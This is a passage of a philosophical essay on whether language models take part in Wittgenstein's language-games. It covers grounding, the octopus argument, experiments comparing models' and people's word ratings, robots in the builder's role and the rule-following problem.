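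The best starting point for this view is remark 23, where Wittgenstein allows for new language-games and does not fix who may play them. Several of his examples there describe what people now do with models, beginning with the first on his list, giving orders and acting on them. When a user tells an agent to delete the old copies of some documents, the agent deletes them and reports how many there were. If it has removed the wrong file, the user says so and the agent restores it. Like the builders' exchange, this one has a call, an action that fits the call, and the possibility of a mistake that somebody can point out. The complaint that models have the words without the activities is therefore weaker against such an agent than against a program that only continues text. People also question models, thank them and argue with them. Even Mallory, who thinks a chatbot's outputs have meaning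 only in make-believe, begins by observing that chatbots appear to be joining our linguistic communities.

Many language-games had moved onto screens before large language models arrived. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, mentions writing letters, visiting libraries and making small talk, and calls their successors digital language-games. A human partner in a chat window also appears only as text, so a model can take the person's place without changing anything else. This limits what the substitution proves, because the games that models have joined most easily are those people already played without face-to-face contact, gestures or a shared room.

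A model can also be a good partner in one game and a poor one in another. Beran was pleased with ChatGPT's explanation of what octopuses use their suckers for. But when he asked it for songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria", it offered Radiohead's "Karma Police", and he almost never felt that it had a hunch of what he was after. Later versions made fewer odd suggestions, but their best ones were songs he already knew. Beran thinks that friends who talk about music overcome such misunderstandings by trusting each other, and he attributes the difficulty to our not having that relation to chatbots rather than to something missing in the machine.

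Writers conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that models take part in language-games people already had, that people and models have made new ones, and that models have a form of life of their own.

### Lyre's three kinds of grounding

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) makes the fullest case that models take part in our existing language-games. He thinks meaning comes in degrees, for people as well as machines, since newborn babies have none and dementia can take it away. He uses "grounding" for what gives a system's words their meaning, and he distinguishes three kinds.

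*Functional grounding* lies in the relations among a system's own representations. The meaning of a bishop in chess is its role in the rules, as the piece that moves along diagonals, and it refers to nothing in the world. Words have such roles too. For example, saying that ants are insects implies that ants are animals. Lyre credits MuZero, a DeepMind program, with functional grounding because it learned the roles of the pieces in chess and other board games by playing against itself. He contrasts it with Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely through brute-force search and rules of thumb supplied by its programmers. He rates the functional grounding of language models as decent.

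*Causal grounding* is contact with the things that words are about. Lyre argues that models have it indirectly, because people who had such contact wrote the texts from which models recover some of the world's structure, including some geography. He compares a model to Papageno, a man who has grown up in a bare room with books, newspapers, radio and a telephone but no pictures. One could give Papageno photographs or television, then direct sight of the world, and finally a body that can move about in it. Lyre doubts that there is a single step at which Papageno's words become properly grounded. But he overlooks how much Papageno gains from the telephone. With it, Papageno can ask people what they mean, make friends and order food, so he is already far better off than a network in pretraining.

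Lyre uses Wittgenstein to explain *social grounding*. The meaning of an utterance lies in its role in a language-game, and people are socially grounded to the extent that they take part in their community's language-games. On his account, the more useful models are, and the more we include them in our linguistic practices and treat them as partners in communication, the more they become participants. He calls this a full analogy to children growing into their language communities, and he thinks the strongest models already have an elementary social grounding comparable to a young child's. Fine-tuning on people's judgements gives them the beginnings of it.

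Yet he calls this grounding weak, because a model's behaviour consists only of language. It has no body and cannot intervene in the world. He adds that on Wittgenstein's view MuZero does not *play* chess, however well it chooses its moves, because playing is a shared public activity and MuZero does not take part in it.

Lyre was writing in February 2024, and models can now act as agents that change files and send messages, so by his own measure their social grounding has increased. His remark about chess is harder to fit with his account. If being included in a practice makes something a participant, a chess program that people play against every day should count as playing. Lyre could reply that playing chess also involves things like offering a draw, accusing an opponent of touching a piece, or letting a beginner take a move back. A language model can do some of these things, while MuZero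 can do none of them. But then usefulness and inclusion are not enough to make something a participant. We also don't regard a pocket calculator as a partner, although it is useful and thoroughly included in our arithmetic.

Models also differ from young children in what they know and how they learn. A three-year-old cannot explain what a mortgage is, but she knows whom to ask for a drink and what happens if she throws it. A model can explain a mortgage but lacks that practical knowledge. If someone corrects a child's use of a word at breakfast, she may use it properly at supper. A model's parameters normally stay the same, and the correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model receives. So a model improves within a conversation, and its successor may improve because of many conversations, but no single model grows into a community through its own dealings with people in the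 way Lyre's analogy suggests.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Lyre does not base his case on how well models talk, because two systems can behave alike for quite different reasons. His extreme example is a program that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a table. The table would be too large to build, but the example shows that good conversation alone does not prove understanding. Asking the model does not help either. When Lyre asked ChatGPT in November 2023 whether it understood the texts it generated, it denied having "true comprehension", but Lyre suspects that OpenAI had fine-tuned it to avoid any appearance of consciousness or personhood.

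O'Connor (2024), in *In the Craftsman's Garden*, considers whether to take a chatbot's words at face value when it asks someone to stop. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, talked for about two hours with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney asked him to stop asking questions and respect its boundaries, and accused him of trying to exploit it. Roose answered that he was only trying to understand, and asked whether it would stay a little longer. Between two people, this would be an exchange about consent and pressure. O'Connor thinks that anyone who ignores "please stop" because it comes from a machine should have a good reason. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues that we should read GPT-3's words differently because it has a "systemic fragility of reference" and is clearly not conscious. O'Connor finds this too confident,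 since even the people who build such systems do not know in detail why the systems behave as they do. She suggests that "I'm not sure" may be the right answer to whether it matters that the speaker is a machine.

O'Connor then turns to Alan Turing and Stanley Cavell, who, as she reads them, both look at what happens in the conversation without first trying to find out what is inside the speaker. Turing imagined an examiner who questions a machine about its sonnet and asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, it objects that one means a typical winter's day. O'Connor points out that the machine adjusts and objects rather than merely repeating things. She also follows the philosopher Juliet Floyd, for whom the real question in Turing's test is "what we will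 say once the screen comes down". With chatbots, the screen has been down from the start, since most users know they are talking to a machine. They argue with it anyway, which is better evidence of a shared practice than a successful deception would be.

O'Connor's later paper, *AIs as fellow participants in the language game* (2025), directly addresses whether models can participate in language-games and concludes, as Fenoglio reports, that behavioural evidence alone cannot settle the question. Wittgenstein's followers can agree without relying on Block's table, because the same words can be different moves in different surroundings. Two actors who exchange vows on stage, for example, do not marry, however well they speak them. One therefore has to look at what people do before and after they speak, as well as at what they say.

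Someone who asks to be left alone wants to go back to her own affairs. When Sydney asked Roose to leave it alone, it had nothing to go back to, because between his messages it was doing nothing in that conversation that he could have interrupted. These surroundings are a reason to understand its "leave me alone" differently from a person's, without guessing about a hidden mind. This reason does not apply to everything a model writes. When a model reports that a file is missing, for example, the report has all the surroundings it needs.

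### The charge of a human-centred picture

Abdel-Rahman (2024) objects to critics who demand more than suitable surroundings. According to Beran, Abdel-Rahman uses Wittgenstein to argue that Noam Chomsky and Robert Brandom rely on an unjustifiably human-centred picture of intelligence when they criticise AI. A critic who makes some feature of human minds a condition of intelligence, and then finds that machines lack it, has shown only that machines are not human. Wittgenstein's remarks on family resemblance also give reason to doubt such conditions.

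The charge that critics turn human features into entry requirements seems to fit Chomsky better than Brandom. Chomsky traces language to an innate endowment of the human species, which puts a machine at a disadvantage that no performance could make up. Brandom requires players to undertake commitments and keep track of other people's, without reference to human biology. Wittgenstein himself, in remark 281, takes living human beings as the standard case and asks what resembles them. A follower of his can therefore object to human features as entry requirements, but can hardly object to comparing machines with people.

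Kesting's *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children* connects the accusation that language models merely imitate with the notion that animals and formerly colonised people, like machines, only imitate "correct" language. This ugly history is a reason to be wary of the accusation when it comes without further argument, but it does not show that a given machine does more than imitate.

### New games, and games of the models' own

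The claim that people and models have made new games is easier to defend, because it does not require models to be much like us. Fenoglio denies that models are players but holds that our exchanges with them are a new type of language-game, in which one side does all the assessing. Coeckelbergh (2017) provides a precedent for this idea in *Technology Games*, a term he coined to treat the use of tools, including social robots, as part of our language-games and form of life.

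For this claim to hold, there must be a practice with its own standards, which newcomers have to learn. Talking to a chatbot meets that test fairly well. Users can ask for ten versions of a letter and discard nine without apology, repeat a question five minutes later, or tell the chatbot to answer as a sceptical accountant would. Treating a colleague this way would be rude or bizarre. Users also learn what counts as doing it badly, such as leaving out background that a colleague would already know.

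The same sentences may even belong to two language-games. *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein*, a talk on who answers for what models produce, distinguishes a language-game in which a model's output counts as speech from one in which it does not, and holds that neither is more correct. A customer may take a reply as advice while an engineer records the same reply as an error of a certain type, and both responses fit ordinary ways of talking. But the two games can conflict, as they did when Air Canada disowned its chatbot's advice, and then somebody has to decide which one applies.

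None of this would show that the machine is an equal player. People also play games with dogs, but a dog that fetches a stick did not help to decide what counts as fetching. In *The Participation Game*, Kennedy and Phillips (2023) propose a more demanding test, a playful competition in which players must apply, bend and stretch the categories people use to make sense of the world. They expect machines to join people in this work. If people adopted a distinction that a model had drawn and argued about how to apply it, the model would have helped to change a game as well as playing it by the existing rules.

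The strongest claim, that models have a form of life of their own, has the least support. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) comes closest to it, describing artificial agents that begin with no language and develop signals for a task that rewards success. It argues that these signals meet the criteria for a language-game because the agents use them regularly, success in the task provides a public standard of correctness, and the signals are part of a coordinated activity. It adds that the agents start with less than Wittgenstein's builders, who already have words like "slab".

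This is a good case for a language-game, at least a small one. It is a weaker case for a form of life, even though Wittgenstein writes in remark 19 that to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life. His imagined builders are a tribe who bring up children and have something to build, whereas the agents have one task, and the experimenters chose both the task and the reward. A form of life would need many related activities and newcomers whom the others teach on the cultural reading, and something alive on the biological reading. The agents are also weak evidence about chatbots, which learned almost all their words from people. Groups of language models do settle on conventions among themselves, but they start with a human language.

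### Feelings and beliefs

Mollema grants that models are language users in Wittgenstein's sense but argues that it is a mistake to infer from a model's participation in our language-games that it feels and believes what it writes. People conclude that a fluent model must be alive because every fluent conversation partner they have known was alive. They assume that the model's words come from the same kind of source as their own.

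Mollema thinks a model's words come from something closer to the literature machine that the Italian novelist Italo Calvino imagined. The machine combines words as in a game, and now and then a combination takes on an unexpected meaning for the reader. A model may even become better than people at recognising emotions and responding to them. Mollema proposes a test for this, named after Robert Solomon, a philosopher of emotion. An AI passes if it displays emotions convincingly and affects people's emotions. Passing would show only that it had mastered the language of emotion, just as the Turing test, on this account, shows only intelligent use of language.

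Crediting the machine with the emotion itself requires a further premise, which Mollema finds in functionalism, here the thesis that a system has a psychological state if its internal states mirror the brain states that give rise to it. Mollema rejects this for present models because they do not maintain themselves. A living thing maintains itself and can die, and on this view its feelings make sense against that background. Drawing on Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston's work on "mortal computation", Mollema concludes that ascribing feelings would make sense only for an artificial form of life that had a body, belonged to an environment and acted in it, and used language as we do.

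This is convincing for pain and fear, but much less so for every word on Mollema's list. The list follows Bennett and Hacker in counting knowing, understanding and recognising as psychological predicates, along with feeling. But if understanding a language is mastery of a technique, as Wittgenstein suggests, it is hard to call something a language user and then refuse to say that it understands a question. Belief is an intermediate case. Wittgenstein's dog can believe that his master is at the door, and an agent that searches one folder and not another behaves as if it believed the file was there. People who say it believed this are explaining what it did, and they need no theory about brain states. They would have more trouble with "it is afraid that the file is lost", since losing the file would not make anything worse for the agent.

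Models also write in character, which makes it harder to attribute even beliefs to them. Shanahan, in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, uses the later Wittgenstein to ask whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in agents whose behaviour may be only role play. A model playing a flat-earther writes that the earth is flat, and we would not use that sentence to predict where the model would look for a file.

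### Being treated as a player

Critics can accept everything said about how people treat models and deny that it matters, because people have treated many things as partners that were not. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard takes ELIZA to show that people easily think a program is communicating with them, but that learning more about how it works makes it clear they were fooled. He compares the case with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people watching him. Bonard adds that recent models are a more complicated case. Hans failed when nobody present knew the answer, and ELIZA had little to offer outside its script, whereas people consult a language model because they do not know the answer.

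A baby is a better comparison. Parents answer her babbling as if it were talk. This does not turn the babble into words, but without it she would hardly learn to speak. Later she uses a word in a situation where nobody has used it to her, refuses what she is offered, and tells her father that he has got the story wrong. By then her parents are no longer being generous in treating her as a speaker. The objection is therefore right that being treated as a speaker is not enough to make someone one, but wrong if it implies that such treatment is only a mistake, since it helps the child learn to speak.

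Being a "player" in a language-game can mean having a standing, which other people can give, or a skill, which they cannot. For example, a woman who has been learning Italian for a month goes into a baker's shop in Bologna, says three words and points. She is a customer because the baker treats her as one and she pays, but his acting as if she spoke Italian does not mean that she does. Likewise, people who confided in ELIZA did not give it the skill. A model has much of the skill, but people withhold the standing when they decline to treat its statements as commitments.

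Martin Stokhof, whom Mollema quotes, predicts that if we grow up with AI in ways sufficiently like those in which we grow up with people, we will have the same attitudes to both. This is plausible, but much depends on what counts as "sufficiently" alike, since the people we grow up with feed us, fall ill and need looking after in their turn. Beran describes Williams (2025) as arguing that relating to chatbots as persons is "parasitic" on the attitude we have to one another. For now that seems right, since we learned to say thank you from people.

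In language-learning apps, the human is the learner and the model is the more fluent speaker. McGrath (2024) writes about conversational AI in one such app, Duolingo, and quotes remark 23 on speaking as part of an activity. The program has the larger vocabulary and corrects the learner's verbs, so it would be odd to insist that only the learner is taking part. Still, a learner who doubted a correction would do well to ask someone who grew up speaking the language.

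## How much of a word's use can be learned from text alone

A chatbot that corrects someone's Italian verbs has learned its Italian mainly from text. If most of what people do with words can be learned this way, that supports the view that learning how words are used is learning what they mean. Defending the view that there is no language without a form of life requires showing that some of what text leaves out is essential, so that a speaker who lacked it would not really be using the words.

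In remark 78, Wittgenstein compares knowing how many metres high Mont Blanc is, knowing how the word "game" is used, and knowing how a clarinet sounds. He writes that anyone surprised that we can know something and be unable to say it may be thinking of the mountain but certainly not of the clarinet. Text can state the height of Mont Blanc completely, but someone who has read that a clarinet sounds mellower than an oboe may still not recognise one on the radio. The use of a word falls between these two cases, and how much of it can be learned from text probably differs from word to word.

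### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They distinguish *form*, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, from *meaning*, the relation between a form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A corpus contains expressions but not intents, so in their view a system cannot learn the pairing from it.

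In Bender and Koller's octopus story, to which Gubelmann replied, an octopus that has learned only from two islanders' messages impersonates one of them, B. It succeeds while the other, A, only wants to chat about her day, because small talk has mainly a social function. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear chases A and she asks how to defend herself, an agreeable reply is no use to her.

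Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help against the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller thought more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But models that have read far more can answer questions nobody had asked before, so this part of the argument was wrong. Bender and Koller also point out that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Models do learn German from text, so the finding is evidence about how children learn, not about what text contains.

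Bender and Koller consider a program that learns to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages, without any translations to compare. They suggest this would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply preserves the argument about intents, but if we treat every such success this way, what a system can do with words is no longer evidence about meaning. They are right that Wittgenstein's "use" is more than distribution in a corpus, but it includes translating, which is on his list of language-games.

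Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they think it would be unfair to ask the model to run a program when it has never seen any inputs or outputs. Colleagues objected that shared code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a system could learn from these tests, but only if a developer had equipped it to recognise them.

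Ordinary training seems to make that condition unnecessary. Suppose a file defines a function that adds two numbers, and a later test says that the function returns 5 for 2 and 3. Training penalizes a network less if it gives "5" a high probability at that point, so it rewards the network for working out what the function does, though nobody has explained what a test is. Ordinary prose contains checks too, as when a recipe warns that the cake will sink if you open the oven early.

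Such checks work best where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a formal result by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can emulate the meaning of a language from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent in a strong sense, but that the task can become uncomputable once the same expression takes different values in different contexts. "Two plus three" is transparent, but "this" and "there" in the extended builders' language are not, because their values depend on where somebody is pointing.

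### Writing as a trace of what people did

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) answers the octopus argument with an idea close to Lyre's indirect causal grounding. People's dealings with things shape what they write, so a long causal path connects Paris to a model's sentences about Paris. People also depend on such paths when they talk about Napoleon or electrons.

Rhee recognizes that a causal path from words to things is not enough for reference, since a photocopy of a letter about Paris also has one, and asks what it takes to make use of that inherited connection. We cannot look into another person's mind, so we judge whether she is referring to Paris by whether she can tell the French city from the one in Texas, accept a correction and return to the same topic later. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile* and thinks that models may have a derivative form of it, though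 they do not refer as people do. This test is close to Wittgenstein's idea of use. Reading could prepare someone to pass it when the topic is Napoleon, but would be less help when the topic is the sound of a clarinet.

Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that a community shares. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the content of each entry comes from the senses and is in the person who looks it up. They illustrate this with Wittgenstein's beetle in a box, but the example undermines their account, because people would use the word "beetle" the same way even if the box were empty. A model's use of "clarinet" would be deficient only if the model could not do something with the word that people can do, such as pick a clarinet out of a row of instruments.

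### How people and models rate words

Psychologists have tried to measure how much a language model can learn about the senses and the body without having either. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 English words and compared the results with published ratings from 829 people in one collection and 3,500 in another. Seven of the 18 scales, such as how exciting a thing is, had no direct connection with the senses. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body, such as the torso. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings have these experiences.

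The researchers counted how often a model agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with one another. This happened in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales unconnected with the senses, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the scales for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the last two groups. The table gives some of the correlations between the models' average ratings and people's, where 1 means that both put the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the figures come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

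| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much one experiences it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much one experiences it with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, while GPT-4 also learned from images. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to sight, and how closely a scale related to sight accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Google's models, PaLM without images and Gemini with them, it accounted for only 26%. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, which makes it harder to attribute all of the improvement to images.

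Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is the weakest area partly because people seldom write about it. Someone describing a kick says where the ball went but not how the hip moved. Xu and colleagues also note that GPT-3 needed as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, so text is a very inefficient way to learn even where it can replace experience.

The geometry of colours that Piantadosi and Hill cited already suggests that text carries some information about what we perceive, despite the weak scores on the sensory scales. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also cite work that recovered coordinates in space and time from the internal states of language models. People write that pink is a pale red and that Lyon is two hours from Paris by train. Enough remarks like these determine most of a map of colours or places, but the map doesn't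 enable anyone to point to something red.

### What newer models do with abstract words

Xu and colleagues collected their ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. The researchers then checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of one kind from people also drew many of that kind from each model.

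The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In another experiment with 235 abstract words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better.

The result was quite different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model scored 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people, and larger models came closer to the human figure. A model asked how strongly a noun relates to emotion rates it much as people do, but when left to choose what to say about the noun, it tends to mention something other than emotion.

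This difference is probably not a defect in how the models use the words. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of courts, rather than of being cheated at school, hasn't misunderstood the word. Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that learning from text is part of the cause, but they also found that models were moderately closer to people before fine-tuning. Some of the difference therefore comes from how companies train chatbots to answer, rather than from what text leaves out.

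Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tried to close the gap for the senses and movement by training GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch speakers' ratings, which covered only the senses, also improved the model's results for English words, to 0.58, and its ratings for movement.

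These ratings are numbers that people typed, so the model could learn much of what it lacked from text, without smelling or touching anything. But when the same researchers trained a version on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings hardly improved. A person who had learned how much shouting involves the mouth would not need to learn it again when asked in a different way. This suggests that training on the ratings taught the model partly about the body and partly how to fill in a rating scale.

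Smell remains difficult for models in more than one kind of test. Wu and colleagues saw some of their smallest gains for smell, perhaps because most words get low smell ratings, which give a model little to learn from. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compared ratings predicted from learned word vectors with people's choices among made-up words. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing but only 0.18 for smell.

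### When words run programs

These tests required models only to write. A coding agent also runs the programs it writes. If a program stops with an error, the agent reads the message, changes a line and runs it again.

In Sellars's terms, running the program is a departure from language into the world, and reading the result is an entry from the world into language. For words like "file", "run" and "crash", the agent has both. Besides reading about files, it can open one, change it and find it changed later. By Bender and Koller's definition of what a Java program means, the agent now has both members of the pair, the program and what it does. The octopus in their thought experiment lacks the second, because it cannot build the catapult and see whether it throws coconuts.

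An agent can run a program to see whether it crashes, but this doesn't always show whether it is the program the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes her drafts, every command may run without an error, so she has to tell it that drafts are not rubbish. The agent therefore depends on people to correct its use of "tidy" much more than its use of "crash".

Fine-tuning also uses the results of running code. Bender and Koller say that their argument covers systems trained only to predict text, and that a system could learn some meaning from data that includes more than form. Today's chatbots and agents therefore fall outside the argument as stated, though it still applies to their pretraining on text.

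### A robot in the assistant's place

Robots can connect a word like "slab" to actions on physical objects, as coding agents connect "file" to actions on files. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Humanoid robots from the company Apptronik took metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

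This is very nearly the assistant's job in remark 2, where B passes A the stones in the order A needs them. There is a right piece to bring, and the next worker depends on getting it. In a sense, the robot contains both B and A, who calls for the stones, because one model keeps track of the whole job while another controls the arms and hands. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes such pairs, in which the first model writes a plan and the second turns its instructions into movement commands.

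But an assistant can bring the right piece without responding to the word. Xie and Alanwar tested this with two robot policies, the programs that decide a robot's movements. In scenes where only the instruction showed which task to do, one policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. When the layout already identified a task and the instruction was swapped for a different one, it never completed the instructed task, because it had learned to go by the layout and ignored the words. The other policy followed the swapped instruction in 28% of these trials, and in 42% it completed neither the instructed task nor the one the layout indicated.

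If B fetched a slab whenever the pile looked a certain way, whatever A called, he would not know the builders' language, though A might not notice for weeks. To find out, A would have to call "Beam!" when everything else on the site suggested a slab. The success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial does not show whether the robots there were responding to the words or to their surroundings. It also counts both dropping a bracket and bringing the wrong one as failures, although only the second could show that the robot had misunderstood.

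Robots can also do some of what the extended game requires. A robot with cameras can see where someone points when saying "there", which a reader of transcripts cannot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that checks whether a step has succeeded and suggests corrections. It also describes how Gemini Robotics 2 lets different robots communicate and hand work over to one another. This is closer to A and B than two models in one body, because one robot can fail to do what another expects.

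The robot has no house to build and does not decide which brackets the line needs. This does not exclude it from B's part, since Wittgenstein doesn't say that B knows what A is building. The robot is further from A's part, because A calls for a slab when he wants one for the work. It is further still from belonging to the tribe, whose adults train their children in the language, because engineers trained the robot and it will not train its successor on the site. It plays the part of getting the right thing to the right place, provided that it does so because of the word and not just the layout.

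### Gaps in knowledge or a lack of meaning

The rating experiments look like evidence of gaps in models' knowledge. Models' ratings are close to people's for how pleasant things are and far from them for what people do with their legs, and training on people's ratings narrows the difference. We would expect this of a speaker who is badly informed about certain things. If models could learn nothing about meaning from text, it would be hard to explain why a few thousand ratings help so much.

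People can have such gaps too. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and agree with sighted people on most features but not on colour. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which blind people's grasp of colour words was similar to that of sighted people. Either way, a blind person's colour words have meaning, as does a deaf person's "loud". Sighted people also differ in what they mean by common nouns like "penguin". One study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of such nouns among 100 people, who each assumed that the others shared their own.

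A defender of the form-of-life view can reply, as with people who feel no pain, that a blind person still has a life among others. The defender can add that rating experiments are the wrong place to look for a lack of meaning, because they only elicit more words from the model. A model that rated every word exactly as people do would still not have kicked a ball. That is true, but people do not show that they know the word "kick" by rating it either. They show it by kicking when a coach tells them to, complaining that somebody kicked them, and writing match reports. A model can already write the reports, and a robot could learn to kick on command. The robot could also say that somebody had kicked it, but the complaint would lack much of its usual point if the kick had not hurt.

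The experiments therefore have different consequences for different words. A text-only model can't recognise a slab, lift it or bring it when someone calls "slab", but engineers can add these abilities. For "owe", the model lacks a place among people who lend money and have to pay it back, which no camera or arm would supply.

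## Whether continuing a pattern is following a rule

A model, like a child, learns each word from a finite number of examples and then has to handle uses that none of them covered. Wittgenstein studies this situation through arithmetic lessons, where nobody doubts that there is a right way to continue.

In remark 185, a pupil has learned to write a series of numbers when given an order such as "+2", for which he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. He has done well in every test up to 1000. When his teacher has him continue the "+2" series further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, and he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up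 to 3000.

More than one rule fits any finite series. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) uses the example 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, 10 if it is to add 2 and 4 by turns, and 7004 if the *n*th number is 1165*n*³ − 6989*n*² + 12814*n* − 6988. Most people would say 16 and take 7004 for a joke, but the three numbers alone don't rule it out.

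### Signposts and a diary

Wittgenstein does not think we can settle the matter by saying that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. In remark 190, he says that the criterion for how someone means a formula is, for example, the way we always use it and the way we learned to use it. If the teacher explains "+2" by means of another rule, the pupil may take that rule in an unexpected way too. Remark 201 states the resulting paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action, because every course of action accords with it on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that every action could then also be made to conflict with the rule, so it would make no sense to speak of accord or conflict.

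Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding, which comes from giving one interpretation after another as if each needed another behind it. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show it in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. Remark 198 gives the example of a walker who has learned to react to a signpost in a certain way. Her learning explains how she came to take the left-hand path, but she is going *by the signpost* only because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. For the same reason, he says, there cannot have been just one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule.

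In remark 202, Wittgenstein concludes that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. The pupil who writes 1004 thinks he is following the rule, but we can say he is wrong because there is a practice of adding 2 that doesn't depend on what he thinks. If he could follow a rule "privately", thinking he was following it would be the same as following it.

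In remark 258 Wittgenstein imagines someone for whom seeming right and being right coincide. This person keeps a diary of a certain sensation, writing "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. He cannot define the sign, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, to impress the connection on himself. Impressing it on himself should mean that he will remember the connection *correctly* in future, but nothing distinguishes a day when he really has S again from a day when he only seems to. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", Wittgenstein writes, and this only means that we cannot talk about "right" here. In remark 265 he compares checking one memory by another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents are true.

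The diary example is not a direct objection to language models, because their words are not private. Anybody can check a chatbot's use of "pain" or "plus" against the ordinary use, so Fenoglio uses the private language argument only to prepare his case. The newspaper comparison is more useful. When a user asks a chatbot whether it is sure, the second reply comes from the same parameters as the first. If the replies agree, that is some evidence that the first wasn't a chance slip, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the model always makes. If the question is a sum, a program that calculates it can reveal such a mistake.

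### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made the pupil's case harder in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and philosophers often attribute it to "Kripkenstein". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains it in detail.

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He says that in the past she meant not addition but *quaddition*, which he defines as follows:

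*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

When she worked out that 12 plus 10 is 22, she also gave the correct answer to 12 quus 10. Every sum she has done so far fits both functions. They differ for the first time at 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 but quus gives 5 because 68 is not less than 57.

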